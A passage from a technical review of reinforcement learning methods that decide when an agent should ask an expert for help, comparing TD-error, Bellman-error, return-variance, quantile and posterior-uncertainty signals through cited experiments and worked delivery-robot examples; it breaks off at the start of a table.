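- Bellman residual minimization adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to make the squared Bellman error as small as possible.
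- Fitted Q-evaluation trains the estimate towards targets from an older copy of itself, as most modern agents do.
- Monte Carlo estimation trains directly on observed returns.

The methods ranked differently by Bellman error than by value error, even on data from the policy itself. Residual minimization usually had the lowest Bellman error and the highest value error. The mismatch was larger with noisy data. Each cell in the table gives the mean squared Bellman error, then the value error as a fraction of the average true value, both averaged over ten training runs.

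| Task | Residual minimization, policy's own data | Residual minimization, noise 0.5 | Fitted Q-evaluation, policy's own data | Fitted Q-evaluation, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.50 | 38.96 / 0.03 | 144.04 / 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.23 / 0.63 | 0.09 / 0.01 | 169.78 / 0.22 |
| Walker2d | <0.01 / <0.01 | 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.05 / <0.01 | 35.38 / 0.21 |
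| Ant | 2.54 / 0.16 | 0.35 / 0.56 | 37.95 / 0.11 | 343.37 / 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 1.11 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.63 | 45.58 / 0.02 | 483.69 / 0.10 |

In Humanoid, switching residual minimization to the noisiest data cut its Bellman error from 1.11 to 0.07 but raised its value error from 6 to 63 percent. Anyone watching only the Bellman error would have concluded that the estimates had improved. On the same data, fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error almost 7,000 times larger than residual minimization's, but a value error of only 10 percent.

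In a smaller experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues separated the effect of cancellation from that of missing data by training on a single 1,000-step episode that contained every relevant transition. In Hopper, residual minimization reached an average Bellman error of 0.07 but an average value error of 5.54, about 77 times as large. For Monte Carlo estimation, the value error was only 1.4 times the Bellman error. Step-by-step plots showed that Bellman errors stayed small wherever neighbouring states had similar value errors, even when those value errors were large. The step-by-step comparison is closer to a query rule's task than the comparison of methods is, because the rule has to compare different states under a single value function.

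Bellman error tracked value error more closely when the method stayed the same and the test data came from the policy being evaluated. For value functions trained by residual minimization on datasets with different amounts of noise, the correlation between the two errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across tasks. For fitted Q-evaluation, after Fujimoto and colleagues removed the 30 percent of cases with the largest Bellman errors, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.81 in four tasks and 0.11 in Humanoid. When they tested the same functions on slightly noisy data, the correlation became negative in all five tasks for residual minimization and ranged from −0.90 to 0.85 for fitted Q-evaluation. So a rise in Bellman error may be a useful warning for an agent that follows its usual policy in its usual surroundings, but these results give little reason to rely on it elsewhere.

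### After the action and before it

An agent can compute a TD error only after it acts, because the error depends on the reward and the next state. In some tasks that is early enough. For example, a robot whose predictions start to fail when it enters an unfamiliar corridor can ask for help before it goes further. In state D, however, the agent has already incurred the whole loss by the time it sees the first error.

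An agent that asks for help in order to learn can wait until an episode ends before asking. *Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that averages the absolute TD errors over each finished episode and compares the result with those of recent episodes. If the latest episode falls in the top fraction and the budget allows, the agent picks the starting point with the highest average in its recent history and asks the expert to demonstrate a whole episode from there. In three simulated navigation tasks, this agent reached the expert's level and converged more than 50 percent faster than four alternatives. In a pilot study with 18 people, it also took less of their time. Demonstrating whole episodes means the expert doesn't have to take over suddenly, but the agent has already made its mistakes by the time it asks. In a noisier environment, a starting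 point could also rank high because episodes from there depend on luck.

A rule that asks before acting needs a prediction of the TD error. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, propose training a second model to predict how large the first model's errors will be. For a prediction $f(x)$ of an outcome with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, the expected squared error splits in the same way as the squared TD error:

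$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \mu(x)\big)^2$$

The second model learns to predict the left-hand side. Subtracting an estimate of $\sigma^2(x)$ leaves the part of the error that comes from ignorance. Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating the variance from repeated outcomes at the same input. With two outcomes, the estimate is half the squared difference between them, and subtracting it from the average squared error gives exactly $\delta_1\delta_2$. The method therefore needs the same second draw as before. When a second draw is unavailable, they recommend setting the variance estimate to zero and treating the predicted error as a pessimistic measure of ignorance, which is reasonable if the noise is about equal everywhere.

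The second model has to learn from errors on data that the first model has not yet trained on. The first model's errors are small on data it has already fitted, so training the second model on them would make it underestimate future errors. A reinforcement learning agent regularly gets suitable examples, because it can measure the error on each new transition before learning from it. But the error at a given state changes once the agent has trained there, so the second model also needs features that reflect the training so far. Lahlou and colleagues use features such as how densely the existing data cover the state. They found that the input alone was not enough, which is consistent with a 2022 criticism by Bengs and colleagues that models trained directly to predict uncertainty do so poorly.

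An error predictor can detect mistakes that all the members of an ensemble make in the same way. The members agree in that case, so their disagreement gives no warning. The predictor learns from how wrong the estimates turned out to be, which includes the full size of a shared mistake. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) notes that this formulation suits someone who wants to know the risk of one particular predictor instead of the average risk over many possible ones. The risk of one predictor is the relevant one for a deployed agent, because the agent acts on a single value function.

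Some evidence from image classification suggests that such error predictions carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Lahlou and colleagues trained a network on photographs of animals and vehicles, and an error predictor on classes they had held back. When they tested the network on photographs of house numbers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble of five networks. The two methods were equally good at telling unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones.

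Lahlou and colleagues' reinforcement learning test was much smaller. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and a second network predicted its squared TD error for each action from the density of past data around the state. The agent added this prediction to its Q-values to encourage exploration. Over five runs, it learned faster than three alternatives, including one based on an ensemble. The researchers did not subtract an estimate of noise from the predicted error, so in a random environment the bonus would also reward actions with unpredictable outcomes. This is a known fault of exploration methods based on prediction error.

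The method is also weaker for Q-values than for image labels. An image label is a fact about the world, but the target in a TD error depends partly on the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. Even a perfect predictor of squared TD errors would give the squared Bellman error plus noise, and it would still give zero for the overrated detour at the junction.

### Critic Confidence Guided Exploration

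Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Some Supervision Required*, try to solve this by adding up the Bellman errors along the agent's future path. Their method, Critic Confidence Guided Exploration, is for an agent that can consult an oracle during training. The oracle is another policy, which may not be a good one. The agent has an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates their Q-values.

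Their measure begins with the squared Bellman error of one step, which they obtain by subtracting the variance of the target from the expected squared TD error. They then take the discounted sum over future steps and its square root, which made training more stable:

$$\mathcal{E}(s,a) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \epsilon(s_t,a_t)^2\Big]}$$

The critic learns this quantity as an extra output. After each step, it moves $\mathcal{E}(s,a)$ towards $\sqrt{\epsilon(s,a)^2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{E}(s',a')^2}$, just as it moves a Q-value towards the reward plus the discounted next value. For the delivery robot, the dry cell has a Bellman error of 2, so $\mathcal{E}$ is 2 there. At the junction, the Bellman error of the detour is zero, but $\mathcal{E} = \sqrt{0 + 0.9 \cdot 2^2} \approx 1.9$, close to the true value error of 1.8. The agent can use this number before it moves, but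 it can only learn it from steps out of the dry cell, which also correct its value estimate.

The sum doesn't remove the problem of scale. A value function that is wrong by 100 everywhere, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a Bellman error of 1 at every step, so $\mathcal{E} = \sqrt{100} = 10$. $\mathcal{E}$ is at least as large for random errors of size 1. Squaring each Bellman error before adding discards its sign, which is needed to distinguish errors that accumulate from errors that cancel.

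To decide whose action to take, the agent adds $\mathcal{E}$ to each Q-value as an allowance for how good the action might turn out to be. It compares its own action $a$ with the oracle's suggestion $\bar{a}$ through the ratio

$$k = \frac{\big[Q(s,\bar{a}) + \mathcal{E}(s,\bar{a})\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{E}(s,a)\big]}{Q(s,a)}$$

If $k$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the agent takes the oracle's action, and the actor trains to imitate that action. Otherwise the agent takes its own action, and the actor trains to increase the Q-value. Tai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for most tasks and suggest values near 0.1 for tasks where exploration is harder.

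The ratio requires $\bar{a}$, so the agent must consult the oracle at every step before it can calculate $k$. The method helps the agent decide whether to follow advice it already has, but saves no queries. That matters little when the oracle is a program, but a person would have to answer at every step.

The ratio also doesn't work as a rule for asking when unsure, because uncertainty about the agent's own action appears with a minus sign and so makes the agent less likely to follow the oracle. The agent defers when high uncertainty makes the oracle's action look promising, which makes sense for exploration. But a deployed agent using the same ratio would be more likely to choose its own action the less certain it was about that action. In addition, when $Q(s,a)$ is negative, dividing by it gives a negative $k$ for a suggestion that looks better, so the agent rejects it.

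Tai and colleagues' derivation removes the noise, but their implementation reintroduces it. They explain in an appendix that computing the average inside the square would require access to the distribution of rewards and next states, which is impossible except in the simplest environments, so they use single transitions instead. They acknowledge that this inflates the estimates, which is the double-sampling problem again, and that the learned quantity is much closer to the total uncertainty.

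For example, suppose the robot has finished learning and correctly values the wet passage at 6 and the detour at 8. The true Bellman errors are all zero, but the squared TD error for the passage averages 64, so the learned $\mathcal{E}$ is 8 for the passage and 0 for the detour. If the robot plans to take the detour and the oracle suggests the passage, then $k = (6 + 8 - 8)/8 = 0.75$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the robot follows this bad advice. Without the noise, $k$ would be −0.25 and the robot would reject it. If instead the robot plans to enter the passage and the oracle suggests the detour, the noise lowers $k$ from 0.33 to −1, and the robot rejects good advice.

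Tai and colleagues tested the method on four of the simulated bodies that Fujimoto and colleagues used. For each body, they trained two oracles of different quality and compared the Bellman measure with the variance between two Q-networks. They ran each combination 50 times, training for a million steps each time. With the right oracle, the method always did better than the same learning algorithm without one. In Ant, where the ordinary learner tended to get stuck standing still, an oracle that could mostly walk helped the agent learn to walk in about 15 percent of the usual number of steps.

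The choice of oracle affected the results far more than the choice of uncertainty measure. In HalfCheetah, the oracle determined whether the method did better or worse than learning alone, and in Ant, an oracle that was itself stuck slowed learning slightly. The variance between networks worked a little better than the Bellman measure in two tasks and worse in one. These results don't show whether either measure identifies the right moments to follow the oracle, because Tai and colleagues did not include a version that followed it equally often at random moments to separate the benefit of timing from that of having an oracle at all.

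They also tracked the Bellman measure by itself in four smaller tasks, over 150 training runs with varied settings. In the pole-balancing task, it rose while the agent was discovering new states and fell as the predictions improved. In a lunar landing task, it rose and then levelled off, so it did not meet Charpentier and colleagues' requirement that epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains longer in the same environment. Noise may be part of the reason, though new states and growing Q-values would have a similar effect.

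### Uses that fit the signal better

The TD error is more useful as an average over many steps than as an alarm at a single step. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) suggested using this average to judge whether a teacher is reliable. The teacher computes its own TD errors on the student's experience, and a high average relative to its value estimates indicates that its value function has not converged. A designer could apply the same check to an agent before deployment, using data from the policy the agent will follow. Fujimoto and colleagues found that, on such data, the Bellman error usually rose and fell with the value error. In a nearly deterministic environment, a high average would be a good reason to train longer or keep an expert available, but a low average would not show that the agent can safely act alone.

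The TD error can also miss danger during deployment, because it measures surprise. A robot that expects to drop a cup, and does drop it, has a TD error near zero, even though its low value estimate correctly warned of the failure. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) applies this idea of treating a low value as a warning to vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. It trains a predictor of the probability that the robot will complete its task, using a TD loss that draws successive predictions towards each other. The monitor uses the TD error only in training, and flags a failure when a score based on the predicted probability crosses a threshold. Across the models and benchmarks tested, predictors trained with the TD loss gave more accurate probabilities than the same predictors trained without it, and better-calibrated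 predictors tended to be better at ranking failed attempts above successful ones. Early in an attempt, though, the TD-trained predictors did no better than predictors trained directly on final outcomes.

Unlike the discounted Q-value in the Tower of Hanoi test, a probability of success doesn't fall just because the goal is far away. But it still doesn't account for what the expert could do. If the cup is already falling, the monitor gives a strong warning even though asking the expert wouldn't help.

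*ValueFormer* (2026) relies on human judgement to detect mistakes. Its network takes a robot's camera images and outputs two numbers for every frame, a smooth estimate of value and a sharper signal for mistakes. The training labels for mistakes use records that remote-control stations already keep of when the operator stepped in. Adding these records raised average precision, a measure of how well the warnings match real mistakes, from 0.38 to 0.82 on held-out data. The detector flagged 95 percent of mistakes before the operator reacted. Such records show when a person thought help was needed, which a TD error cannot, but collecting them requires someone to watch the robot during training.

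## Estimating the spread of returns

A squared TD error reflects both randomness and the agent's lack of knowledge. The randomness should be removed if the agent is looking for gaps in its knowledge, but it is useful if an expert can prevent bad luck. However, the squared TD error only captures the randomness in a single step, and the danger may lie several steps ahead. The variance of the return covers the randomness from the current action to the end of the episode, and an agent can learn it from the same experience as its Q-values.

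### The second-moment recursion

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For the return $G$ the average is the Q-value, so the agent only has to learn the average square, or second moment, $M(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G^2]$. The return is the reward for this step plus the discounted return from the next one, $G = r + \gamma G'$, which gives

$$G^2 = r^2 + 2\gamma r G' + \gamma^2 G'^2$$

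Given the next state and action, $G'$ averages to $Q(s',a')$ and $G'^2$ averages to $M(s',a')$. Therefore

$$M(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r^2 + 2\gamma r\, Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a') \,\big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(G) = M(s,a) - Q(s,a)^2$$

The equation for the second moment of the return has the same form as the Bellman equation, with $r^2 + 2\gamma r Q(s',a')$ as the reward and $\gamma^2$ as the discount factor, so the agent can use the same learning methods. *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Sobel, 1982) derives formulas for the variance and all higher moments of discounted returns. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2013) extends the second-moment equation to undiscounted episodes and proves that TD learning can estimate the second moment.

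A deterministic path gives a quick check, since its variance should be zero. Suppose the agent receives rewards of −1 and then 10, with no discounting. At the last step, $Q = 10$ and $M = 100$. At the first step, $Q = 9$ and $M = 1 + 2 \cdot (-1) \cdot 10 + 100 = 81$, so the variance is $81 - 9^2 = 0$.

The formula printed in Singi and colleagues' 2023 paper fails this check because it omits the factor $r$ from the middle term, which becomes $2\gamma Q(s',a')$. On the same path it gives $M = 1 + 20 + 100 = 121$ and a variance of 40. Anyone who builds on the paper will need to restore $r$ to correct this slip in the printed formula. Without it, each step adds a spurious $2\gamma Q(s',a')(1 - r)$ to the second moment. Where step rewards are small, that is roughly twice the value of the next state, so whether the result crosses a threshold would depend partly on how well the agent is doing.

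For the delivery robot, the wet passage ends in +10 or −10, so $M = 100$. Its $Q$ is 6, so the variance is $100 - 6^2 = 64$. The detour has $M = 1 - 18 + 81 = 64$ and $Q = 8$, so its variance is $64 - 8^2 = 0$.

There is also a recursion for the variance itself. Sobel credits Daniel Heyman with the observation that it follows from the law of total variance, which splits a variance into the part that the next step resolves and the part that remains afterwards:

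$$\mathrm{Var}(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(s',a')\big]$$

If the Q-values are correct, the first term equals the average squared TD error, so the return variance is a discounted sum of the same noise that kept the TD error high on the wet floor. The uncertainty measure of Tai and colleagues, as they implemented it, adds up nearly the same noise but discounts it by $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma^2$. That is why the measure came to 8, the standard deviation of the return, for the passage.

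### Learning the variance from experience

Most early methods learned $M$ and subtracted $Q^2$. Tamar and colleagues did this because the equations for the value and the second moment are linear, unlike the equation for the variance, so they could reuse existing convergence proofs. The subtraction can give a very inaccurate variance when values are large compared with their spread. Suppose the true value is 100 and the true variance is 64, so $M = 10{,}064$. If the agent has learned $M$ exactly but overestimates the value by 1 percent, it computes a variance of $10{,}064 - 101^2 = -137$. A rule that triggers a request for help only when the variance exceeds a threshold would treat this state as safe.

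Tamar and colleagues got negative variances even without sampling error. In a chain of 30 states, where the agent moved forward with probability 0.7 and back otherwise, they approximated the value with a straight line and the second moment with a parabola. The resulting variance was negative in the last two states. They fixed this by requiring $M \ge Q^2$ when fitting $M$.

The direct recursion avoids the subtraction. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) describes applying it by treating the squared TD error as the reward and, for the ordinary return, the squared discount factor as the discount. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) presents this as much simpler than learning the second moment separately. The estimate stays positive if it starts positive, but squared Bellman errors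 inflate it while the Q-values are wrong.

The variance estimate depends on the value estimate. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) analyses an agent that learns the value and the second moment from the same stream of transitions. An error in the value estimate acts like an error in the reward of the second-moment recursion, and its effect is limited by the largest value error over the later half of the data. A designer should therefore wait for the Q-values to settle before trusting the variance estimate.

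Estimating the variance of returns can reveal risks that the value function doesn't show. Tamar and colleagues mapped the variance for a maze in which the agent steers a ball between obstacles, with noise in the ball's speed and a reward of −1 per step. The value fell roughly in line with the distance to the target, but the variance was higher in an area before the first turn at the top of the maze than at the point farthest from the target. An agent that asked for help when the value was low would have prioritized the farthest point over this riskier area. The map took 3,000 simulated runs, compared with 1.25 million for the brute-force estimate they used to check it.

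An agent that knows the variance of one policy still has no simple way to find a policy with lower variance. Sobel shows this with two rooms and a discount factor of 0.5. Room 1 gives a reward of 0 at every step and room 2 gives a reward of 1. Under one policy, the agent moves from room 1 to room 2 immediately, and under another it stays in room 1. Neither policy involves chance, so both have zero variance. If a first step is added that leads to either room with equal probability, the variance is 0.0625 under the moving policy and 0.25 under the staying policy, because the rooms differ more in value under the staying policy. The agent therefore can't minimise variance one step at a time, as it can maximise expected return. A query rule doesn't need to minimise variance, because it only measures the spread of returns under a policy the agent has already chosen.

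### HULA

Singi and colleagues built such a rule, called HULA, short for human-in-the-loop uncertainty-aware learning agent. The agent trains without an expert. It learns Q-values as usual, using a table when it knows its exact position and a neural network when it sees only the cells around it. It learns $M$ from the same steps, assuming that it will always take the action with the highest Q-value next. Training stops when the Q-values converge.

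After deployment, the agent computes the variance for its current state at every step. If the variance reaches a threshold, the agent executes the expert's action. Otherwise it executes its own. Raising the threshold makes the agent ask less often, so a designer can adjust its behavior anywhere from always asking to never asking without retraining it.

For comparison, Singi and colleagues trained agents that could call the expert during training as an extra action. An expert who is always right is worth calling every time, so they subtracted a penalty for each call and trained a separate agent for each penalty size. They left the penalty out when scoring the agents. In the fully observed grids, each of these agents made about 70,000 expert calls in training. A human expert who needed ten seconds per answer would spend about 194 hours on a single penalty setting.

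The experiments used three grids. In the trap grid, the agent must avoid cells that end the episode. In the shortcut grid, a dangerous alley offers a faster route to the goal. In both, the agent observes its position and loses a little reward with each step, and the slippery floor leaves it a 0.45 chance of moving as intended. The third grid is partially observed, and several places in it look the same to the agent.

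Singi and colleagues first checked whether the agent had correctly identified the states with the highest return variance. They ran the trained policy many times without an expert to measure the true variance, then counted how many of the states with the highest estimated variance were also among those with the highest true variance.

| Grid | Share correct among the top five | Share correct among the top ten |
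|---|---|---|
| Trap | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shortcut | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Partially observed | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The 0.2 means the agent found only one of the five riskiest states in the shortcut grid. How much this matters depends on how close the variances are, because swapping two states with nearly equal variances counts as a full miss. The test also compares only variances, so even a perfect score would not show that help raises the return most in these states.

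In the trap grid, HULA's average return was about the same as that of the penalty-trained agents for the same number of calls for help. In the partially observed grid, HULA's average return was higher when the agent could make between three and eight calls, and about equal when it could make more. In the shortcut grid, the penalty-trained agent had the higher average return.

In the delivery example, the HULA robot trains alone and learns that the detour is worth 8 and the passage 6, so it takes the detour. The detour's return has no variance, so the robot never asks for help. A robot that trains with an expert whose moves don't slip learns that the passage plus one call is worth 10 minus the penalty for calling. With a penalty of 1, it walks to the passage and asks, and it earns 2 more than the HULA robot once the penalty no longer counts. Singi and colleagues saw the same behaviour in the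 shortcut grid, where the penalty-trained agent headed for the places where it would ask for help and the HULA agent had learned a route that avoided most of them. Training without an expert avoids 70,000 calls, but the agent can't learn to plan routes that rely on help.

A penalty controls the number of calls only indirectly, though. For the robot, any penalty below 2 produces one call and any penalty above 2 produces none. Singi and colleagues could not find a penalty that made the agent cross the shortcut grid with two calls, and they suspected that a high penalty distorts the reward so much that the agent no longer learns the task. With HULA, they only had to change the threshold.

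The experiments did not compare HULA with an agent that asked for help equally often at random moments, or with one that used epistemic uncertainty. The results show that help at high-variance states is worth having in these grids, but not that variance is better than other signals for deciding when to ask.

### Why a measure of chance was enough

HULA measures a purely aleatoric quantity, and in the slippery grids the agent asked for help in places whose odds it had already learned. By the reasoning about state A, where a coin flip decides the payoff, such a query should be useless if the expert can only name an action. It helped here because the expert could remove the measured spread, either by moving without slipping or by seeing the whole map.

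Suppose the detour is closed and the robot has to use the passage. Its return has a mean of 6 and a variance of 64. If the expert never slips, asking for help guarantees a return of 10, so the query is worth 4. If the expert slips as often as the robot, the expected return stays at 6 and the query is worth nothing. The variance of the robot's own return is 64 in both cases, so a variance threshold of 50 makes it ask even when the expert can't improve the expected return.

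A well-trained agent can face high variance because it has chosen a good gamble. In Sobel's numerical example, again with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can take a certain return of 3 or wait. Waiting gives no reward at first, but each period brings a 20 percent chance of moving to a state worth 20. The expected return from waiting is 3.33, with a variance of 13.9, so an agent that maximises expected return waits, as would an expert facing the same odds.

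Under partial observation, a query helps only if the expert sees more than the agent. The robot that can't tell two halls apart earns +10 or −10 by turning left, depending on the hall, so its return has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. If an expert with a map can name the safe turn in either hall, the query is worth 10, but an expert who sees only the same patch of cells as the robot can't help.

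Identical-looking places also distort the variance estimate. The second-moment recursion assumes that the agent's next observation contains everything relevant to what follows. Suppose one office always leads to the hall where turning left is safe. With a reward of 0 for the first step and a discount factor of 0.9, the return from that office is always 9. But the agent has a single entry for both halls, with $Q = 0$ and $M = 100$, so it computes a variance of $0.81 \cdot 100 = 81$ for the office. It would ask for help there, although the return is certain.

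### Learning the whole distribution

Variance doesn't show whether unusual returns are good or bad. A storeroom that yields 2 four times in five and 22 otherwise has a mean return of 6 and a variance of 64, the same as the wet passage. An agent that uses a variance threshold to decide when to ask for help would treat the two alike, even though the passage can end in the stairwell and the storeroom never yields less than 2.

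To tell them apart, the agent has to learn the distribution of its returns. The random return $Z$ obeys a version of the Bellman equation, which *QUOTA* (2018) attributes to Bellemare, Dabney and Munos:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma Z(s',a')$$

The $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. Quantiles are one way to represent the distribution of returns. The quantile at level 0.1, for example, is the value that separates the worst tenth of returns from the rest. The algorithm QR-DQN, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), represents each return distribution with $N$ equally weighted points, which estimate the quantiles at evenly spaced levels.

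The agent fits each point by quantile regression, which *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) explains through its loss function. If $u$ is the observed value minus the estimate, the loss at level $\tau$ is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbb{1}[u<0]\big)$$

For $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1 times the distance for an observation above the estimate and 0.9 times the distance for one below it, so the estimate settles where a tenth of the observations lie below it. The agent uses the reward plus the discounted quantiles of the next state instead of complete returns, just as Q-learning uses the next Q-value.

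With five quantiles, at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the passage's returns become −10, 10, 10, 10, 10. The agent can still compute their mean, 6, and their variance, 64. The storeroom, where a fifth of the returns are high, becomes 2, 2, 2, 2, 22, which mirrors the passage's returns around the same mean. An agent that decides by the lowest quantile would ask for help at the passage but not at the storeroom. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a network that takes any level as an input and returns the quantile at that level, so the agent can examine the lowest returns at as many levels as it likes.

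Considering only bad outcomes makes sense when the expert's role is to prevent accidents. If the expert could instead secure the return of 22 in the storeroom, a query there would be worth 16, four times as much as a query at the passage.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel et al., 2026) applies a measure of this kind to simulated cars at junctions without traffic lights. During training, the car asks an expert for help when its epistemic uncertainty is high or when the lower quantiles for its intended action vary a lot. The expert is a rule-based controller that has the positions of all vehicles, including those the car can't see. After training, the car drives without the expert.

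At three quarters of the maximum traffic, the same kind of learner succeeded 67.0 percent of the time without advice and 73.5 percent with it. At full traffic, the rates were 55.3 and 60.7 percent. Each method had three training runs, and the gains are about as large as the variation between runs. They appeared only when the car followed the expert for several steps at a time. None of the published variants switches off the return-based trigger, so how much it contributed is unknown. At an obstructed junction, the expert's decisions also depend on vehicles that the car will never see, which limits what the car can learn from those decisions.

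Abouelazm and colleagues also used the return signal after training, with no expert available. The car braked to a stop whenever the signal was higher than 90 percent of the values from a validation set. With this rule, it completed 76 percent of its drives in the lighter traffic, slightly more than the best version without it.

Their measure is the variance within the lower tail, which reflects how much the bad outcomes differ from each other, not how bad they are. If the tail covers the worst fifth of returns, every outcome in it for the wet passage is −10, so the variance is zero. A query rule based on this variance would give the car no reason to ask for help. The average of the tail, known in finance as the conditional value at risk, is −10 and would reveal the danger.

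### Where return variance misleads

Singi and colleagues reason that when the variance is low, the agent is certain of the outcome and help is less useful. This holds when the agent is certain of success, but help may be most useful when it is certain of failure. In the table, the chance of crossing the wet passage safely varies, while the detour stays closed and the expert never slips.

| Chance of a safe crossing | Expected return alone | Return variance | Value of the query |
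|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 3.96 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 64 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.2 | −6 | 64 | 16 |
| 0.01 | −9.8 | 3.96 | 19.8 |

As the chance of failure rises, the variance of the return peaks when success and failure are equally likely and then falls, while the value of asking for help keeps rising. A robot that asks only when the spread exceeds a threshold of 50 therefore asks when it is likely to cross safely but not when it is almost certain to fail. An agent that also checks its expected return can distinguish a low chance of failure from a high one.

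The variance is also calculated as if the agent never gets help. Suppose a dry corridor leads to the passage, with a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9. The variance is 64 at the passage, 51.8 one step before it, 42.0 two steps before it and 34.0 three steps before it. With a threshold of 40, the robot asks three times, although in the corridor the expert can only tell it to keep walking. The call at the passage would have removed all the risk, but the earlier estimates leave out that call. Without discounting, the variance is 64 along the entire corridor and the robot asks at every step. A designer can find the risky step from the first term of the direct recursion, which is 64 at the passage and 0 in the corridor.

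Estimating return variance requires rewards, but many robots learn by imitating recorded demonstrations that contain none. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory as HULA, keeps the threshold and the training without an expert but uses the spread of actions instead of returns. The robot generates each movement by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To measure its uncertainty, it samples positions near its gripper and checks whether the predicted corrections point the same way. If they point in several directions or scatter widely, it asks an operator to take over for a few steps. In simulated and real tasks, the robot needed fewer interventions and performed better than with the alternatives tested. But corrections can also point in two directions because two ways around an obstacle are equally good, in which case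 the operator's help would not improve the result.

Return variance is least useful in states the agent has never visited. If the agent's tables start at zero, an unvisited state has $M = 0$ and $Q = 0$, so its variance is 0 and the robot enters without asking. A neural network extrapolates from other states, so its variance estimate may be any number, including a negative one. Return variance can also miss changes in familiar states. A robot that trained while the passage was dry has learned $M = 100$ and $Q = 10$ for it, which gives a variance of 0, so it will cross without asking on the first morning the floor is wet.

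## Estimating how little the agent knows about its values

Return variance can be zero in a state the agent has never visited, even though the agent knows least about such states. The posterior variance of the value should be high there. In principle, an agent can estimate it by sampling environments from its beliefs, computing the Q-values of its current policy in each one, and taking the variance of those Q-values for each state and action.

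The randomness of individual outcomes doesn't add to the posterior variance of the Q-value. For the wet passage, which ends in +10 or −10, possible environments differ only in the probability $p$ of crossing safely, and the Q-value is $20p - 10$. Suppose the robot starts by treating every $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Before its first crossing, the Q-value has an average of 0 and a posterior variance of 33.3. After two safe crossings, the average is 5 and the posterior variance is 15. After 10,000 crossings, 8,000 of them safe, the posterior variance is 0.0064, while the return variance is still 64.

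A robot that works from camera images can't solve thousands of sampled environments before each decision, so researchers have looked for ways to learn the posterior variance from experience or approximate it with a few value estimates.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

The agent's uncertainty about a Q-value comes partly from the next step and partly from everything after it. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, use this to pass uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones, as the Bellman equation does with value. Let $\hat\mu$ and $\hat P$ be the average reward and transition probabilities in an environment drawn from the agent's beliefs, and let $\bar P$ be the average of $\hat P$. Without discounting, the equation is

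$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s',a')$$

where $\nu$ is the local uncertainty, the part that comes from this step alone:

$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat\mu(s,a)\big] + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big]}{\bar P(s' \mid s,a)}$$

$Q_{\max}$ is the largest size any Q-value can have. The first term of $\nu$ covers ignorance about the reward, and the second covers ignorance about where the action leads. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the solution $u$ is never smaller than the posterior variance if the policy is fixed, rewards are bounded and the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode. They also assume that the agent's ignorance about one state is independent of its ignorance about the states that follow.

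The proof starts from the Bellman equation for a sampled environment, $\hat Q = \hat\mu + \sum \pi \hat P \hat Q'$, where $\hat Q'$ is the Q-value one step later. Because the reward is independent of what follows, the two variances add. What follows is a weighted average over next states and actions, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The proof can therefore bound each next state separately. For each one, the uncertainty splits into an error in the transition probability, which contributes at most $Q_{\max}^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat P]$, and an error in the next value, which contributes $\mathrm{Var}[\hat Q']$. Together these give

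$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat Q(s,a)] \le \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat Q(s',a')]$$

The rest of the proof is by induction, working backward from the end of the episode. After the last step, both $u$ and the variance are zero. If $u$ is at least as large as the variance at one step, replacing the variance with $u$ on the right-hand side cannot lower the result, so $u$ is also at least as large one step earlier.

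For the wet passage, we can treat the goal and the stairwell as next states with known values of +10 and −10, so $Q_{\max} = 10$.

| Crossings so far | Average Q-value | Posterior variance | Solution of the equation |
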